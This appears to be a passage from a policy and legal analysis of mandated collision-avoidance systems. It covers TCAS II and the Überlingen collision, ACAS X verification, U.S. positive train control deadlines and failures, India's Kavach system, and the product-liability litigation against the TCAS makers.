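TCAS II could have saved both aircraft at Überlingen by reversing its advisories, so that the Boeing climbed while the Tupolev continued down. Version 7.0 allowed this between two equipped aircraft only if at least nine seconds had passed since the first advisory and at least four remained before the predicted collision. The new direction had to be predicted to give more separation than the old one, and more than 100 feet. The aircraft also had to be more than 100 feet apart already in the new direction. The designers had set these limits because pilots might stop trusting a system that often changed its instructions.

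The Boeing and the Tupolev descended together at similar speeds, less than 100 feet apart, so they never met the last condition. Two equipped aircraft are unlikely to descend together like this in a simulation where pilots always obey their advisories. Engineers discovered the weakness after version 7.0 entered service.

A correction, change proposal 112, had already been developed by July 2002. Eurocontrol calculated that it would have reversed the instructions at Überlingen and kept the aircraft far enough apart, provided the Boeing's crew followed the new instruction. In version 7.0, only the unit with the lower identification number can start a reversal between two equipped aircraft, and at Überlingen that was the Tupolev's unit. The reversal would therefore have switched the Tupolev's unit to "descend", which its crew were already doing, and the Boeing's crew would have heard an instruction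 to climb.

There had also been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided. The captain of one followed a controller's order to descend although TCAS II had issued an advisory to climb. The other aircraft was following its own advisory to descend.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 1997 | Standard for version 7.0 approved |
| Late 1999 | Airlines begin to install version 7.0 in the United States |
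| January 2001 | Near collision in Japan |
| Before July 2002 | Engineers develop change proposal 112 |
| July 2002 | Collision at Überlingen |
| June 2008 | Standard for version 7.1 approved |
| 2010 | First use of version 7.1 |
| December 2011 | EU regulation requires version 7.1 |
| March 2012 | EU deadline for new aircraft |
| December 2015 | EU deadline for older aircraft |

Version 7.1 contains an extended form of the proposal, which detects when two aircraft are chasing each other vertically and also covers threats without TCAS. A separate proposal, number 115, introduced the "level off" instruction, which is sometimes stricter than the situation requires because the designers preferred wording that pilots could not misunderstand. The FAA therefore expected controllers to see more aircraft level off unexpectedly.

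Crews notice the new reversal logic only when they need it, but according to *TCAS II version 7.1*, it should improve safety significantly. Even so, the new standard came six years after the collision, and more than seven more years passed before every airliner covered by the EU rule had to meet it.

Some delay was reasonable. A reversal that saves two aircraft in one encounter might cause a collision in another, so American and European engineers had to simulate the whole logic again. They also had to make sure that version 7.1 worked with older units on other aircraft, and manufacturers then had to get the new software approved. But the engineers already had a correction in 2002, and technical work alone probably doesn't explain a 13-year gap.

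The United States was even slower to act on older equipment. It allowed many aircraft that already had version 6.04a, a standard from 1993, to keep using it except in airspace where aircraft cruise only 1,000 feet apart. FAA's *AC 120-55C* (2011) noted that the international standard called for version 7.0.

If a law has to prescribe the logic, it could require the regulator to decide on a proposed safety correction within a fixed time and publish its reasons. It could also let the regulator order an urgent update, with a separate deadline for installing it. Requiring the regulator to approve the correction within a fixed time, rather than just decide on it, would be riskier because the regulator might have to approve it before the simulations were finished.

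### ACAS X and the attempt to prove it safe

Engineers wrote the logic of TCAS II as a large set of rules with many exceptions, so a change to one rule can have unexpected effects elsewhere. For its successor, ACAS X, researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory working for the FAA instead modeled how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave, assigned each outcome a penalty, and had a computer calculate the best advisory for every situation. A near collision has a very high penalty, issuing an advisory has a small one, and reversing an advisory has a somewhat larger one.

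The computer starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards:

*Cost of an advisory now = its immediate cost + the average, over all likely next situations, of the lowest cost from there on*

The results fill a large table. In flight, the unit estimates which situations the aircraft may be in, looks up the penalties and chooses the advisory with the lowest average penalty. The designers can change the balance between safety and unnecessary advisories by changing the penalties and recalculating the table. But the table has too many entries for a person to check by reading it.

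Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Johns Hopkins University tried to verify the collision avoidance system ACAS X mathematically. For each advisory, they worked out the positions and speeds from which a pilot who followed it would stay clear of the other aircraft. They proved these conditions correct using a proof-checking program, then compared them with the advisories in a development version of ACAS X. In some situations, which flight trials could easily have missed, the system's advisory did not meet the conditions.

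The proof covers every situation that fits its assumptions, but the basic version assumes that the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed and that the pilot responds as expected. Neither assumption held at Überlingen. Simulations based on encounter models can include pilots who disobey and aircraft that change course, but they only sample the possibilities. A regulator needs both kinds of evidence, because a proof can expose errors in the logic and a simulation can estimate how often the assumptions fail.

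ACAS Xu, the version for drones, is harder to verify. Its table is too large for some aircraft computers, so researchers compressed a prototype's table into 45 small neural networks that approximate it. In 2017 a team at Stanford University developed a method for proving statements about such networks, for example that a network would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. The team proved several statements and found counterexamples to others. The proofs don't rule out errors outside the statements tested.

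The FAA now accepts ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, as an alternative to TCAS II, but does not require airlines to use it.

### The Washington collision and the limits near the ground

On 29 January 2025, a regional airliner about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with an Army helicopter, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter had a working transponder, so the airliner's TCAS II could detect it, and the airliner's crew heard "traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision. They received no resolution advisory. The aircraft collided at roughly 300 feet, and TCAS II issues no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet.

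TCAS II restricts its advisories in stages at low altitude. It stops issuing "increase descent" below 1,450 feet above the ground, "descend" below 1,100 feet, and all resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet. An aircraft near the ground has little room to descend, and aircraft around an airport often pass close to each other on purpose. A pilot who climbs suddenly during a landing may also create a new conflict.

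Lowering the limit might have helped in Washington. Just above 1,000 feet, a resolution advisory comes 15 seconds before closest approach. If a pilot took five seconds to respond and then climbed in the way TCAS II is designed for, the aircraft would gain about 200 feet. An airliner with its landing gear and flaps down might gain less, but a gap much smaller than 200 feet would have prevented this collision.

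The same change could also cause many unnecessary advisories. The NTSB found 15,214 occasions near the airport between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. This total gives some idea of how often a more sensitive system might interrupt a landing. In 85 of these cases, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically, which should have prompted someone to move the helicopter route long before the collision.

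Congress has turned its attention to equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast through a system called ADS-B. Since January 2020, the FAA has required most aircraft in busy airspace to broadcast their position, but not to receive other aircraft's broadcasts. The NTSB calculated that a receiver with suitable alerts could have warned the airliner's crew nearly a minute before the collision. The Army helicopter was not broadcasting, so the airliner would have had to get the helicopter's position from a ground station that relays radar data.

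In December 2025 the Senate passed the ROTOR Act, which would require any aircraft that must broadcast its position to also be able to receive position broadcasts from other aircraft by the end of 2031. It would also narrow the military's exemption from broadcasting. In February 2026 a majority of the House of Representatives voted for the bill, but not the two-thirds it needed under a fast-track procedure. The leaders of the House committees had introduced their own bill, the ALERT Act.

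An ADS-B receiver can show pilots where other aircraft are and warn them earlier than TCAS II, but it does not indicate which way to go. A mandate for receivers should therefore specify what the alerts must do at low altitude. Lawmakers should also ask how often those alerts would sound during ordinary landings at a busy airport. They could find out from recorded traffic around Reagan National before anyone installs the equipment.

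## Approving installations and setting deadlines: train protection

An airline can install TCAS II on one aircraft at a time, and each unit is useful as soon as that aircraft flies near another with a transponder. Positive train control (PTC) provides no protection until the equipment on locomotives, beside the track and in the railway's office works together. Locomotives must also respond to the equipment of every other railway whose tracks they use. Congress gave the railways seven years to get PTC working, and they took twelve.

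### How PTC stops a train

A PTC system has four parts, according to Railway News' *What is Positive Train Control (PTC)?*. A server in the railway's office stores the track layout, speed limits and temporary restrictions. Units beside the track report the state of the signals and the position of the switches, the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another. A computer on the locomotive uses satellite navigation to work out the train's position. A radio network, often at 220 MHz, connects the other three parts.

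Before departure, the crew starts the system, a step called *initialisation*, and the computer receives the train's details and the data for the route. During the journey it treats each danger ahead as a target. At a red signal the train must have stopped, and at a sharp curve it must have slowed down. For a stop, the computer uses the same physics as automatic braking in a car:

*Highest safe speed = √(2 × deceleration × distance to the stopping point)*

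Suppose a freight train can slow by 0.2 metres per second every second. It may travel at up to 45 mph when the stopping point is 1 km away, 32 mph at 500 m and 14 mph at 100 m. These falling limits form the *braking curve*, and the computer intervenes if the train is about to exceed them.

The deceleration is hard to estimate. On a track that falls 1 m in every 100, gravity cancels about half of the braking in this example, so the train needs 2.5 km to stop from 50 mph instead of 1.2 km. The recorded weight may be wrong, and the brakes on a long freight train take time to act along its whole length. If engineers assume weak brakes, the system will stop trains whose drivers would have stopped in time, but if they assume strong brakes, some trains will run past the signal.

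AEB in cars involves a similar choice, but PTC has less to predict because a train cannot steer around an obstacle and the database holds the position of every signal and curve. When information is missing, the computer defaults to the most restrictive case. For example, if a trackside unit stops transmitting, the train may have to stop there even though the line is clear.

### The four accidents that PTC must prevent

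The 2008 law names four kinds of accident, and the rail regulator, FRA, specified what the equipment must do for each. The table draws partly on guidance by FRA (2022).

| Accident | What PTC must do |
|---|---|
| Collision between trains | Stop a train before it enters track without permission, or hold it to restricted speed |
| Derailment from excessive speed | Enforce permanent and temporary speed limits, including those over switches |
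| Train entering a work zone | Stop the train until the dispatcher or a track worker gives permission |
| Train running through a switch left in the wrong position | On lines with signals, hold the train to restricted speed if the switch is wrong or its position is unknown |

At restricted speed, a driver must be able to stop within half the distance he or she can see and must not exceed 20 mph. PTC can enforce the 20 mph limit but cannot measure how far the driver sees. A train can therefore still run into the back of another at low speed, yet FRA's regulations treat PTC as preventing collisions. This compromise is defensible because trains often have to close up behind one another near stations and yards. But a drafter who writes "prevent" into a statute should expect the regulator to decide how much of the danger may remain.

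### From plan to certificate

FRA set out the approval process in *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010), its first rule under the 2008 law. A railway must first get FRA's approval for an implementation plan that states where it will install PTC, in what order, and how the system will work with other railways' trains.

The railway also needs a type approval for the design. A railway with a new design submits a development plan that explains how the system works, while one that buys an existing design can use the approval another railway has already obtained.

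An approved design still has to work on a particular line. The railway asks FRA for permission to test the uncertified system on its tracks, and usually starts with test trains. It then runs a *revenue service demonstration*, in which PTC controls a limited number of ordinary trains under conditions that FRA sets.

The results go into the safety plan, which lists the hazards and how the railway controls each one, and covers testing, maintenance and training. FRA can also require an independent third-party assessment. If FRA is satisfied, it certifies the system. Until then, the railway needs special permission to use it in regular service.

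FRA's *Positive train control systems* (2024), a proposal to amend the rules, estimates how much time railways spend on this paperwork, excluding the engineering work.

| Submission | Estimated hours |
|---|---|
| Implementation plan | 535 |
| Development plan for a new design | 2,000 |
| Reuse of an unchanged type approval | 8 |
| Request for field tests | 40 |
| Safety plan | 8,000 |
| Independent assessment, if FRA demands one | 1,600 |

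Reusing a type approval takes a day instead of a year. The safety plan takes about four people a year because it covers matters that differ between railways, such as slopes, traffic and training. Where many organisations install the same product in different surroundings, a drafter could likewise provide for one approval of the design and a separate approval of each installation.

Certification alone does not show that one railway's locomotives work on another's track. The company that controls a line is the *host*, and a company that runs trains on it is a *tenant*. A tenant's locomotives must communicate with the host's system and obey it, even while crossing between companies' tracks without stopping. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, uses three different PTC systems. Three weeks before the final deadline, the Amtrak Office of Inspector General's *Safety and Security* (2020) described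 interoperability with other railways as something Amtrak still expected to achieve.

After certification, a railway needs FRA's approval for certain changes to the system, and FRA has 45 days to decide. TCAS II has no comparable limit, and its correction after Überlingen took years. This comparison makes the railway rule look slightly better than it is, because the 45 days begin only when the application is complete, and one railway's change, unlike a change to TCAS II, rarely affects equipment worldwide.

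### Why the railways missed the 2015 deadline

When Congress set the deadline of 31 December 2015, the big freight railways had no common system that worked on one another's tracks. In *Rail Safety* (2010), GAO, Congress's auditor, urged FRA to report to Congress on the risks to the programme. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (September 2015) reported that most railways did not expect to finish on time and attributed this to the breadth and complexity of PTC.

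Later progress reports had to cover six kinds of difficulty listed in the U.S. Code (2018): public funding, interoperability, radio spectrum, software, permits, and testing and certification. Some of these were beyond a railway's control. For example, the railways needed more than 20,000 radio poles, and in 2013 the Federal Communications Commission told them to stop building them until it had settled how to protect historic and tribal sites. The commission took about a year to agree on a faster procedure. Public commuter railways also had to fund the work without a freight company's profits.

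In September 2015 several railways, including BNSF and Union Pacific, warned that before the new year they would stop carrying passengers and chemicals that are poisonous to inhale on lines that required PTC. Running those trains without PTC would be illegal, and FRA had said that it would impose fines. A shutdown would have stranded commuters and cut off supplies of chlorine for treating drinking water.

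The threat led Congress to move the deadline on 29 October to the end of 2018 and allow up to two more years for railways that met six criteria. They had to have installed all the hardware, acquired the radio spectrum, trained their staff, submitted a new schedule and certified in writing that they would meet it. They also had to have begun operating PTC. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, Amtrak and the largest freight railways had to have it working, or in a revenue service demonstration, on most of their required territories or route miles. For smaller railways, one territory was enough.

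FRA could not refuse more time to a railway that met the criteria (FRA, 2018). This protected railways from arbitrary decisions, but it also made the later deadline the norm. At the end of 2018, according to FRA, only four host railways reported that they had finished, and every railway without a complete system had qualified for more time. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, FRA announced that PTC was in operation on every mile where it was required.

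### What the delay cost

The best-known crash of the period happened in May 2015, seven months before the first deadline. An Amtrak train entered a 50 mph curve in Philadelphia at 106 mph and derailed, killing eight people. PTC would have slowed the train, but Amtrak had not finished installing it.

Three other fatal crashes happened between the original deadline and the final one. In June 2016 two BNSF freight trains collided head-on near Panhandle, Texas, killing three crew members. In December 2017 an Amtrak train entered a 30 mph curve at about 78 mph in DuPont, Washington, and three passengers died. It was the route's first day of passenger service, and the agencies responsible had opened it before PTC was working. In February 2018 a switch in the wrong position sent another Amtrak train into a parked freight train at Cayce, South Carolina, killing two of the crew.

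Working PTC would probably have prevented all three, so the extension probably led to at least eight deaths. Congress may still have been right to extend the deadline, because a shutdown would have moved many passengers onto the roads, which are more dangerous than trains. Installing PTC can also create danger. At Cayce, the freight railway had switched off the signals while it upgraded them for PTC, so trains temporarily had less protection than before.

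The 2008 law relied on a single deadline with a severe consequence for missing it, and railways could plausibly say that obeying the law meant stopping the trains. Legislatures rarely accept that for a service the public depends on. The extension gave FRA more useful requirements to enforce before the final deadline. By February 2018, FRA had started cases against 14 railways, according to its own briefing. Seven had missed steps in their plans, such as installing hardware by the end of 2016, and seven had failed to submit an annual progress report on time.

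A drafter could include such milestones from the start and attach moderate fines to the steps that a company controls. An extension could then depend on work already done. But a company may meet the milestones in the order that avoids fines instead of the order that brings protection soonest. Installed hardware also provides no protection until it is in use, which may be why Congress also asked the largest railways to have the system operating on most of their lines.

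### Lines and trains without protection

The positive train control (PTC) mandate covers a freight line that carries poisonous chemicals only if the line also carries at least five million gross tons a year. These limits concentrate spending on lines where an accident could kill many people, but they also give a railway reasons to change its traffic. It can ask the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to remove a line from its plan because traffic has fallen or the line has been sold. Either change may reduce the danger, but rerouting the chemicals may only shift it to another line.

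FRA's 2014 rule, as summarised by the U.S. Department of Transportation, revised an exception for freight lines with minimal risk and created another for trains that work around freight yards. Passenger railways can also request an exception for the tracks in a terminal, where trains move slowly and PTC would add complexity.

New Jersey Transit had such an exception at Hoboken. In September 2016 one of its trains entered the station at about twice the permitted 10 mph, ran past the end of the track and brought down part of the roof. A woman on the platform died and about 110 people were hurt. The exception was based on the assumption that trains would enter slowly, but nothing enforced the speed limit. When an exemption depends on how people behave, the drafter could require a simple device that enforces that behavior.

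### When the equipment fails

Positive train control (PTC) supplements the existing signals, so a train whose PTC fails still has some protection. eCFR's *PTC system use and failures* lets the train continue at a reduced speed that depends on what other protection is in place.

| Remaining protection | Type of train | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| No block signals | Carrying chemicals poisonous to inhale | 30 mph |
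| No block signals | Any other | 40 mph |
| Block signals | Passenger | 59 mph |
| Block signals | Freight carrying chemicals poisonous to inhale | 40 mph |
| Block signals | Other freight | 49 mph |
| Signals in the cab with automatic train control | Any | 79 mph |

Block signals keep trains apart by dividing the line into sections. If positive train control (PTC) fails on a line where it is the only way to send the crew movement orders, the train must run very slowly until the dispatcher has cleared the section ahead. The crew reports the failure as soon as it can do so safely. If the fault is in the locomotive, the train may go no further than the next place designated for repairs.

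A train whose PTC fails before departure generally may not leave, but if the same fault occurs en route, the train only has to slow down. The difference makes sense because a train stopped between stations can strand its passengers, while one at a terminal can wait or change locomotives. The stricter rule also gives the railway a strong reason to maintain the equipment.

In 2023 PTC failed to initialise on about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains, according to FRA. These figures leave out faults in the locomotive's own equipment, which usually affect one train. Railways also reported eight failures that affected a whole system. That March, a server problem delayed or cancelled Amtrak trains on several routes, as Johnston (2023) reported in *PTC issues cause Amtrak cancellations and delays*. When a mandate connects every train to a few servers, one fault can stop many trains at once,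 which a fault in the older trackside equipment could hardly do.

*Positive Train Control (PTC) Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM) Study* (Vieira, Brosseau and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from four railways and found that human error caused the most disruption, followed by faults in locomotive equipment. The researchers calculated that making human errors 2.5 times rarer would cut the delay that PTC causes by more than 18%. Making locomotive hardware faults 2.5 times rarer would cut the time trains spent without protection by 45%. A railway that mainly wants punctual trains might therefore invest in training, while a regulator concerned with safety would gain more from better hardware.

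The study was published in July 2026, but the work ended in 2021, so the data are old. Many events had no known cause. The railways had once aimed for no more than one false brake activation per million train miles, but they and the researchers did not agree on new targets. A drafter who wants a system that is reliable as well as safe should probably put a target in the rule.

Congress expected some failures after the 2015 law's final deadline, and a temporary rule let trains run at reduced speed even if PTC had never started. That rule expired at the end of 2022. In October 2024 FRA proposed restoring it for failures that affect several trains. Affected trains could run under the limits in the table for 24 hours, then at restricted speed. Railways supported the proposal, but trade unions feared it would delay repairs. Two commuter railways said their recent outages had lasted about two hours,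 which suggests that 24 hours would usually be enough.

By July 2026 the proposal was still not part of the regulations, so FRA had to decide such cases individually. On 5 December 2025 the servers of two connected railways in Florida failed. FRA allowed them the same day to run without PTC until the end of 8 December, with speed limits and other restrictions (*Brightline Trains Florida’s and Florida East Coast Railway’s Requests to Operate*, 2025).

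Planned work may leave far more passenger trains unprotected than these failures do. FRA expects passenger railways to request about three multi-day outages a year, averaging 1,700 train movements each. The total, about 5,100 movements, is over 20 times the number of passenger trains in the 2023 figure for failed starts. No accidents happened during the approved outages between 2022 and early 2024, but two years is a short record for rare events. FRA wants railways to show that each outage is as short as possible and to explain how they will prevent all four kinds of accident without PTC.

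### The 79 mph railway

The limits of 49, 59 and 79 mph are much older than PTC. They come from a 1947 order by the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), then the federal railway regulator.

The ICC had already tried a smaller mandate in 1922, when it ordered 49 railways to install automatic train stop or train control on at least one passenger division each, a stretch of line often more than 100 miles long. The railways had until 1925. An automatic train stop applies the brakes if the driver does not respond to a restrictive signal, while train control can also enforce a speed limit. The ICC extended the requirement in a second order in 1924, but it later stopped adding lines and allowed some railways to remove the equipment.

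Requiring a system on one division first provides evidence and limits the consequences of a mistake. Congress might have learned a lot from such a trial before it required PTC everywhere. But the ICC let railways choose different technologies, and a locomotive equipped for one could not use another. The ICC also didn't specify what results would justify the next step. A drafter who starts with a trial should require a common interface and set the date and the test for extending the mandate.

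In April 1946 an express ran into the back of a stopped passenger train at Naperville, Illinois, killing 45 people. The express had been travelling at about 80 mph on a line with signals. The ICC's order of June 1947 required block signals wherever passenger trains ran at 60 mph or more, or freight trains at 50. Where any train ran at 80 mph or more, the railway also had to install an automatic train stop, train control or signals inside the cab. The railways had until the end of 1951 to comply.

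Some railroads installed the equipment. The Santa Fe, which ran fast trains between Chicago and California, put train stops on much of its route and kept its higher speeds. Many others lowered their limit to 79 mph. Passenger numbers were falling after the war, so few managers wanted to pay for equipment that would save the remaining passengers only a few minutes. In 2024, after those companies were gone, FRA still gave 79 mph as the low end of the range of normal top speeds for passenger trains.

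Slowing down was lawful and made trains somewhat safer. A train that slows from 100 to 79 mph has 38% less energy in a crash. But one that slows from 80 to 79 mph needs only 2.5% less distance to stop, and that change would have made almost no difference at Naperville. The railway avoided the whole cost of protection while reducing risk very little. Passengers on the faster lines lost more time, since 100 miles takes 76 minutes at 79 mph instead of an hour at 100 mph.

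A threshold creates this problem when a large cost begins at a single point but the danger does not begin there. The drafter can ask what a company will do just below the threshold and whether that would be acceptable. Using several thresholds, each adding a modest duty, gives companies less to gain from stopping just short of one. In 2008 Congress replaced speed as the main test with whether a line carried passengers or poisonous cargo. In the Chatsworth crash, which prompted the law, the passenger train was moving at only about 42 mph.

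### Kavach in India

India is installing train protection without a statutory deadline like the one in the United States. Its system, Kavach, reads radio tags on the track to find the train's position, receives signal information by radio and brakes if the driver does not. The government owns the railway, so the same ministry sets the target, pays for the work and reports on progress.

Indian Railways tested early versions of Kavach on trains from 2016 and adopted it as the national system in 2020. Its research body approved version 4.0 in July 2024. A year later the railway put that version into service on 324 km between Mathura and Kota, on the busy line from Delhi to Mumbai, and said it was preparing to equip lines across the country within six years. By the end of January 2026, version 4.0 covered about 1,300 km.

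That is about 2% of a network of roughly 69,000 km. To cover all of it in six years, the railway would have to equip about 11,500 km a year. The target looks very optimistic, even though work should get faster once factories and crews have experience. The railway also has to upgrade roughly 1,500 km fitted with earlier versions, because it started installing the system before the design had settled.

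No outside regulator can fine the ministry for falling behind, so pressure comes mainly from Parliament, the press and accidents. A collision near Balasore killed more than 290 people in June 2023 after a signalling fault sent a train onto an occupied track while the signals showed that the way was clear. Critics pointed out that the line had no Kavach, but Kavach relies on the same signalling and would probably not have stopped the train in time. Faster installation would have to come with better checks on the equipment that supplies Kavach's information.

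## Settling who pays when a required system fails

A mandate specifies who must install a safety system, but often not who pays when the system fails to prevent an accident. Courts in Germany, Switzerland, the United States and Spain worked on that question for more than a decade after the Überlingen collision of July 2002. In that collision, one crew followed a controller's order to descend despite a TCAS II instruction to climb.

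### Managers, a state and an airline

Swiss prosecutors charged eight employees of Skyguide, the air traffic company that was guiding both aircraft. In September 2007 a district court near Zurich convicted four of them of negligent manslaughter and acquitted the rest. Three managers received suspended sentences of one year, and the judge criticised them for leaving one controller in charge at night.

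The fourth had been responsible for maintenance work on the equipment. According to DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007), the sentence was a fine of 13,500 Swiss francs and 90 days in jail. But *The Überlingen Case* (Starrantino and Finocchiaro, 2012), a presentation by two Eurocontrol staff, mentions only a suspended financial penalty. The presentation is more likely to be right, because Swiss courts set such penalties in daily units, and 90 units of 150 francs come to 13,500. Nobody appealed the court's decision.

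In July 2006 a court in Konstanz had already ruled in a civil case that Germany was liable for the collision because it had never validly transferred control of this airspace to Switzerland. The Russian airline that operated the Tupolev was claiming €2.6 million from Germany. DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006) reported that DHL, which operated the Boeing, and 19 insurers were claiming another €36 million, while Skyguide's insurer was suing the Russian airline. Germany appealed, then settled with the airline in 2013 before a higher court ruled.

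The Russian airline also had to compensate its passengers' families. International air transport law makes a carrier pay, up to certain limits, even if nobody proves it was at fault.

None of these outcomes depended on a fault in TCAS II. The mandate had added a last line of defence, but Skyguide still had to staff its control centre properly.

### The claim against the makers

Both aircraft carried the TCAS 2000, a model of TCAS II. Honeywell designed it and first manufactured it, and another American company, ACSS, later took over production. The families sued both companies in New Jersey, but in 2005 a federal judge declined to hear the case under *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a court decline a case that would be better heard in another country. Herranz Ballesteros (2013) explains in *Conflicto de jurisdicciones y declinación de la competencia* that the makers had asked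 the judge to do this and pointed out that a related case was already under way in Spain.

American defendants often prefer a foreign court because they expect it to award less. Moving this case to Spain gained the defendants less than they might have hoped, because an international convention required the Spanish courts to apply the law of each company's home state, which was New Jersey for Honeywell and Arizona for ACSS.

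Relatives of 30 dead passengers sued in Barcelona in April 2007, alleging a design defect, a manufacturing defect and a defect in the pilot's manual. The table follows these claims to the final judgment, *Sentencia 649/2014, de 13 de enero de 2015* (2015), from the Tribunal Supremo, Spain's highest court for civil cases. The totals add up the awards to each family.

| | Trial court, March 2010 | Appeal court, May 2012 | Tribunal Supremo, January 2015 |
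|---|---|---|---|
| Design: the software lacked a known correction | Not proven | Proven | Makers excused |
| Manufacture: the units processed altitude data too slowly | Not proven | Proven | Finding stands |
| Manual: it did not clearly put TCAS II above the controller | Proven | Proven | Finding stands |
| Honeywell pays | $3.74 million | $18.5 million | $18.5 million |
| ACSS pays | $6.72 million | $47.5 million | $23.75 million |
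| Total | $10.46 million | $66 million | $42.25 million |

The trial court put 60% of the responsibility on Skyguide, 20% on the Tupolev's pilot and 20% on the makers. The appeal court blamed only the makers and awarded at least $3 million for each death, half from each company. Honeywell's total is lower because the families of 18 of the 30 passengers had settled with it before the appeal court ruled.

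Most parents had each asked for much more, about $4.6 million to $4.75 million from each company. Rodríguez Fernández (2015), in *La responsabilidad internacional del fabricante por productos*, gives two reasons for the difference. The courts refused punitive damages because the makers had not meant to cause harm. They also refused to compensate for the passengers' own suffering because nobody could tell whether they had lived for any time after the impact.

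### A dispute over 100 feet

The alleged design defect was the condition in version 7.0 that prevented the system from reversing its instructions unless the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart vertically. Engineers had already drafted a correction, change proposal 112, that would have removed this condition.

The manufacturing-defect claim was that the aircraft had been more than 100 feet apart for part of the descent, so even version 7.0 should have reversed its advisory. Software has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its approved specification, even if every copy has the same defect.

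Liability for the units therefore depended largely on whether the altitude difference ever exceeded 100 feet. If it did not, the units had followed the logic that the authorities prescribed. Otherwise they had departed from it, and the makers could not blame the authorities.

The German accident investigators found that the conditions for a reversal never arose. The appeal court disagreed, mainly because the units' recordings showed the same altitude for four seconds at a time, which it took as a sign of slow processing. The makers replied that the recorder stored altitude only in steps of 128 feet. The aircraft descended at about 1,900 feet a minute on average, and at that rate 128 feet takes four seconds, so the steps alone could explain much of the pattern. The judges pointed to moments when the aircraft were descending faster, but their finding still looks doubtful.

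The Tribunal Supremo left the finding in place because it could correct only obvious errors in the evidence, not reweigh the evidence. The makers had submitted the source code, but the court said it could not find an obvious error in several volumes of programming language. The judgment is therefore weak evidence of what the units did that night, though it is useful on the law.

A drafter who sets a threshold in the system's logic should also require the recorder to store the relevant measurement in steps smaller than that threshold. In this case, the dispute was over 100 feet, but the recorder data used to help settle it were stored in steps of 128 feet.

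### Why the makers did not pay for the design

The Tribunal Supremo accepted the makers' regulatory compliance defence for the missing correction. In December 1998 an FAA order had made the specification for version 7.0 binding, including its algorithms. Makers could sell only equipment that the FAA had authorised under that order. The FAA did not approve an improved form of the correction until April 2009, almost seven years after the collision.

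The court accepted such strict control because a new version could create other dangers, such as repeated reversals during one encounter, and because units from different makers had to coordinate.

The defence is narrower than it may seem. The court stressed that the makers escaped liability because they had to use this particular design, not because they had met a minimum standard.

The makers also raised a separate defence, that no better design had existed at the time. The court rejected it because the correction had been technically available since 2000. A maker that knows how to build a safer product but cannot lawfully sell it can therefore still escape liability. The court also dismissed the makers' preemption argument because it saw no conflict between federal and state law.

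ACSS also argued that TCAS II had at worst been useless, since the controller and the crew had created the danger. This argument would have protected almost any maker of safety equipment. The court answered that air bags, seat belts and fire protection systems also exist to limit dangers that come from elsewhere. If a defect stops such a product from doing its job, the maker is liable to the people it should have protected.

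### The pilot's manual

The defence did not help the makers with the pilot's manual. ACSS argued that binding rules had dictated the manual's content, but it relied on Spanish law, which did not apply, so the Tribunal Supremo never examined the argument. The court left open whether the defence can cover prescribed instructions.

The court held that a manual must also address mistakes the maker can foresee. Conflicting orders were foreseeable, and some pilots came from countries such as Russia that did not require the system. The makers objected that nobody had shown how different wording would have prevented the collision. The court replied that adequate warnings generally prevent harm, or there would be no reason to require them by law.

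That answer is weak, because it would prove causation in almost any case about warnings. The trial court had better evidence. It found that airlines based their training and flight manuals on the manufacturer's text. A clearer manual could therefore have reached the Tupolev's crew, though they might still have obeyed the controller, as the crew near Fribourg did in 2011.

Regulators should check a required system's manual as carefully as its software. If they write the manual's wording themselves, the law should specify who is liable for it.

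### Why ACSS paid half as much

The appeal court had treated the makers as solely responsible because TCAS II was the last barrier before the collision. The Tribunal Supremo disagreed because air traffic control was also a safety system, its failures had been numerous and serious, and the collision would not have happened if either system had worked. It therefore blamed Skyguide and the makers equally. It left unchanged the appeal court's view that the Tupolev's crew had good reason to trust the controller.

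Skyguide was not a defendant in Barcelona, and Arizona and New Jersey differ on how to treat someone at fault who is not a party to the case. In Arizona, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, and a court may assign a share to a non-party if the defendant gives notice before trial. ACSS met this requirement by blaming Skyguide in its first written answer. New Jersey law, as Honeywell's own expert described it, divides fault only among the parties, so Honeywell got no reduction for Skyguide's share.

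The table shows the result for a death valued at $3 million.

| Law applied | Honeywell pays | ACSS pays | Left for the family to recover elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey for Honeywell, Arizona for ACSS (the actual result) | $1.5 million | $0.75 million | $0.75 million |
| Arizona for both | $0.75 million | $0.75 million | $1.5 million |
| New Jersey for both | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | None |

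The families argued that Arizona makes an exception for products meant to protect people from others' negligence. The experts disagreed about this, so the court applied the general rule.

Two companies therefore paid different amounts for the same defects in the same product. A mandate that applies across borders can't easily prevent this. Within one country, a law can make everyone at fault liable to the victim for the whole loss and let them divide it among themselves afterwards. The victim then doesn't have to find and sue each of them, but a company with a small share of the fault may have to pay a bankrupt company's share as well.

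### Who answers for the approved design?

If the compliance defence succeeds, the victim needs someone else to sue for the design. *Risk Regulation Through Liability Allocation* (2017), an article in Air and Space Law, argues that there may be no one, because those who set standards and certify products are responsible for design choices but cannot be held liable for them. It also concludes that US and EU product liability law would probably have led to similar outcomes in this case.

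In the United States, the government is largely protected from liability for how it regulates safety. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue for the negligence of federal employees, but it excludes *discretionary functions*, which are choices that involve policy judgment. In 1973, a fire that started in an aircraft lavatory filled a Boeing 707 with smoke near Paris and killed 123 people. Those suing argued that regulators had been negligent in certifying the aircraft. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the US Supreme Court rejected the claims because the regulators' decision to check only part of a design was a policy choice about how to use limited staff.

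The exception does not protect the government when an official ignores a specific, binding instruction. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from an oral vaccine alleged that the government had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that its own rules required. The US Supreme Court let the case continue because an official has no discretion to ignore such an instruction.

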